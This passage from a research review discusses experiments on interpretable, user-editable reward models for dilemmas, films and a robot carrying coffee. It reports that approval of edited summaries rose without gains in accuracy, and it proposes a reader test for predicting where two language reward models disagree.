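The names also let people correct what the model infers. After each choice, the program displays what the choice seems to imply about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over the parody *Meet the Spartans* might see "You love emotional depth" and "You prefer to skip humor intensity". But this person may enjoy comedies and just dislike that one. In one version of the experiment, people could keep or remove each statement. In the other, they could change the level on a five-point scale, which for films ranges from "prefer to skip" to "love".

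The program averages the responses for each dimension, counting a removed statement as zero, and rescales the averages to get a set of weights θ̄ that reflects what the person said. It then fits the final weights by minimising

−log P(the person's choices) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|².

The first term fits the weights to the choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards the person's statements. A larger μ gives the statements more influence.

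### Two experiments with dilemmas and films

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. Each person made 20 choices, either about which action was more ethical or understandable, or about which film they would rather watch right then. About a third of each group only made choices, a third could also keep or remove statements, and a third could also change the levels. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other 19.

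For people who only made choices, the researchers compared a model using the ten named dimensions with one using ten random directions. For the two editing groups, they compared models using the named dimensions with and without the person's edits. People in these groups also saw a summary of their preferences from each model and said which they preferred. All three groups rated how accurately each model predicted a new choice. For these choices, the researchers favoured pairs on which the models disagreed. The table shows the advantage of the first model in each comparison.

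| Subject | Comparison | Accuracy (points) | Preference for its summary | Rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Named dimensions vs. random | +8.1 | Not tested | +1.46 |
| | Keep or remove vs. no edits | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| | Change levels vs. no edits | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films | Named dimensions vs. random | +6.8 | Not tested | +2.17 |
| | Keep or remove vs. no edits | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
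| | Change levels vs. no edits | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

Every result except the −0.7 is statistically significant. A gain of 8.1 points is about 1.6 more correct predictions out of 20. Since the random directions also reduce the embedding to ten numbers, the gain comes from choosing meaningful directions and not just from having fewer weights. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the researchers also tested the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. The researchers did not report a comparison with a model that uses the whole embedding.

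The effect of editing is harder to interpret. On dilemmas, keeping or removing statements helped more than changing levels, but on films only changing levels helped. The advantage of editing shrank as the model had more choices to learn from, which makes sense if a person's statements mainly supply information that later choices would have revealed anyway.

### Why approval is not enough

In the film experiment, people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the summary with their edits (+1.07) and rated its prediction as more accurate, although the edits didn't make the model more accurate. This preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, where edits improved accuracy more consistently.

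The gap is wider than the table suggests. Its accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers chose after the experiment, using other participants' data. But people judged summaries and predictions made with the settings used during the experiment, which gave more weight to people's statements. With those settings, accuracy on films rose by only 0.1 points for keeping or removing and 0.5 for changing levels, and neither gain was significant. On dilemmas, it rose by 1.8 points for keeping or removing, which is significant, and 1.1 for changing levels, which isn't. So in three of the four editing conditions, people preferred summaries from models that weren't significantly more accurate.

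People may like an edited summary because it repeats what they have just said about themselves, or because they helped to make it. But they may also be right to like it, since a summary could describe someone's lasting tastes well without predicting what they want to watch at a particular moment, which depends on mood. Twenty choices are also a noisy measure of accuracy for any one person. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that approval can rise without a detectable improvement in prediction, so approval can't be used to measure accuracy.

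Asking readers whether a description of a reward model sounds right can be a misleading way to validate it. Readers might approve of "A gives candour priority over warmth" because it matches what they already believe about A's developer. They might also reject an accurate description because it is complicated, which may be why about half of the participants who compared explanations of the driving agents ranked the most helpful one last. Since readers can err in either direction, requiring a higher average rating wouldn't fix the problem.

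### Explaining what a question is about

Explanations can also help people teach a model by showing them which part of its reward is uncertain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had a robot name the feature it was unsure about before people demonstrated the task again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) then replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two movements, which take less physical effort.

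In the user study, a simulated robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table. It should keep the cup upright and low, and stay away from a laptop and a person. The robot starts with flawed demonstrations that neglect either the laptop or the person. It uses these to estimate how much each feature matters, then asks questions to improve the estimate.

The researchers varied the robot's starting belief and whether the instructions included an explanation. With an informed starting belief, the robot keeps what it has learned about the well-demonstrated features, treats the weight of the neglected feature as unknown and assumes that irrelevant objects probably don't matter. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected feature. The explanation names that feature and adds "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories". Twelve people each tried all four combinations, answering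 ten questions for each of two tasks per combination, or 80 questions per person.

The informed belief and the explanation each significantly improved how well the robot's learned reward picked out good movements. They helped about equally on their own, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. With explanations, people also found the questions easier and understood their purpose better, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But they didn't feel significantly more able to tell the robot what it needed to learn, and their final rankings showed no significant preference for explanations. The average ranks still favoured the two conditions with explanations, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate preference.

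The study shows that, under favourable conditions, an explanation can help people correct a reward. The researchers told participants the four goals and showed them examples of good movements, so the answers didn't depend on participants' own values. The explanation always named the right feature. In practice, the robot has to infer which feature the demonstrations neglected, and it can be wrong.

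There is also a cost to directing people's attention. When the robot gives an explanation, its model of the person's answer becomes

P(first preferred) = σ(β × the sum of wᵢdᵢ over the named features),

where w is a feature's weight, d is the difference between the two movements on that feature and β reflects how reliably people answer. All other features drop out. The answers therefore show whether distance from the laptop matters, but they say nothing about how much height above the table is worth giving up for it. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features.

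This is a serious limitation for value differences. People with A's values and people with B's values both like warmth, so both groups will give the same answers if we ask them to consider only warmth.

### What remains untested for language reward models

The experiments with dilemmas and films involved ten weights for one person, who knew the right answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found 15 dimensions for chat model responses, such as conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with participants. These dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between responses, compared with about 15 percent for dilemmas and films, and overlapped more. It is unclear whether editing them would correct a language reward model. Many people also share a reward model, so no single person's edits are automatically right.

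Interfaces for collecting preferences don't fill this gap either. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reviews six of them, three of which are for language models. Those three help people compare or rank responses, but none is described as showing people what the reward model has learned.

Some researchers have tested whether explanations help a reader predict a language model's answers, a property called simulatability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations, a design that would suit reward models. Human studies are hard to scale, so researchers increasingly use language models as the readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict another model's answers and found that rewriting explanations more fluently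 didn't necessarily make them more useful. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation by guessing the answer from the question alone. Its success then doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who read a description can predict where two language reward models will disagree. The obvious test is to give people the description and some new pairs of responses, then ask whether the models will prefer the same response and, if not, which one each will prefer. Scoring this test takes care, because a reader who knows that A puts candour first and B puts warmth first, but not by how much, might expect a disagreement whenever one response is franker and the other is warmer. Under the same bell curves, that happens in half of all pairs, but the models disagree on only about 41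 percent of those, because in the rest one difference is large enough to outweigh the other in both models.

A reader with the description would be right on roughly 70 percent of all pairs when judging whether the models agree. Someone who always answered "they agree" would be right on 80 percent without having learned anything. If the test used equal numbers of agreements and disagreements, the informed reader would score about 81 percent and the other person 50. The test should also include a group without the description, since people may be able to guess some of the answers from the responses. Another group could read the description with the names A and B swapped. If readers rely on the description, this group should usually get the direction of the disagreement wrong.
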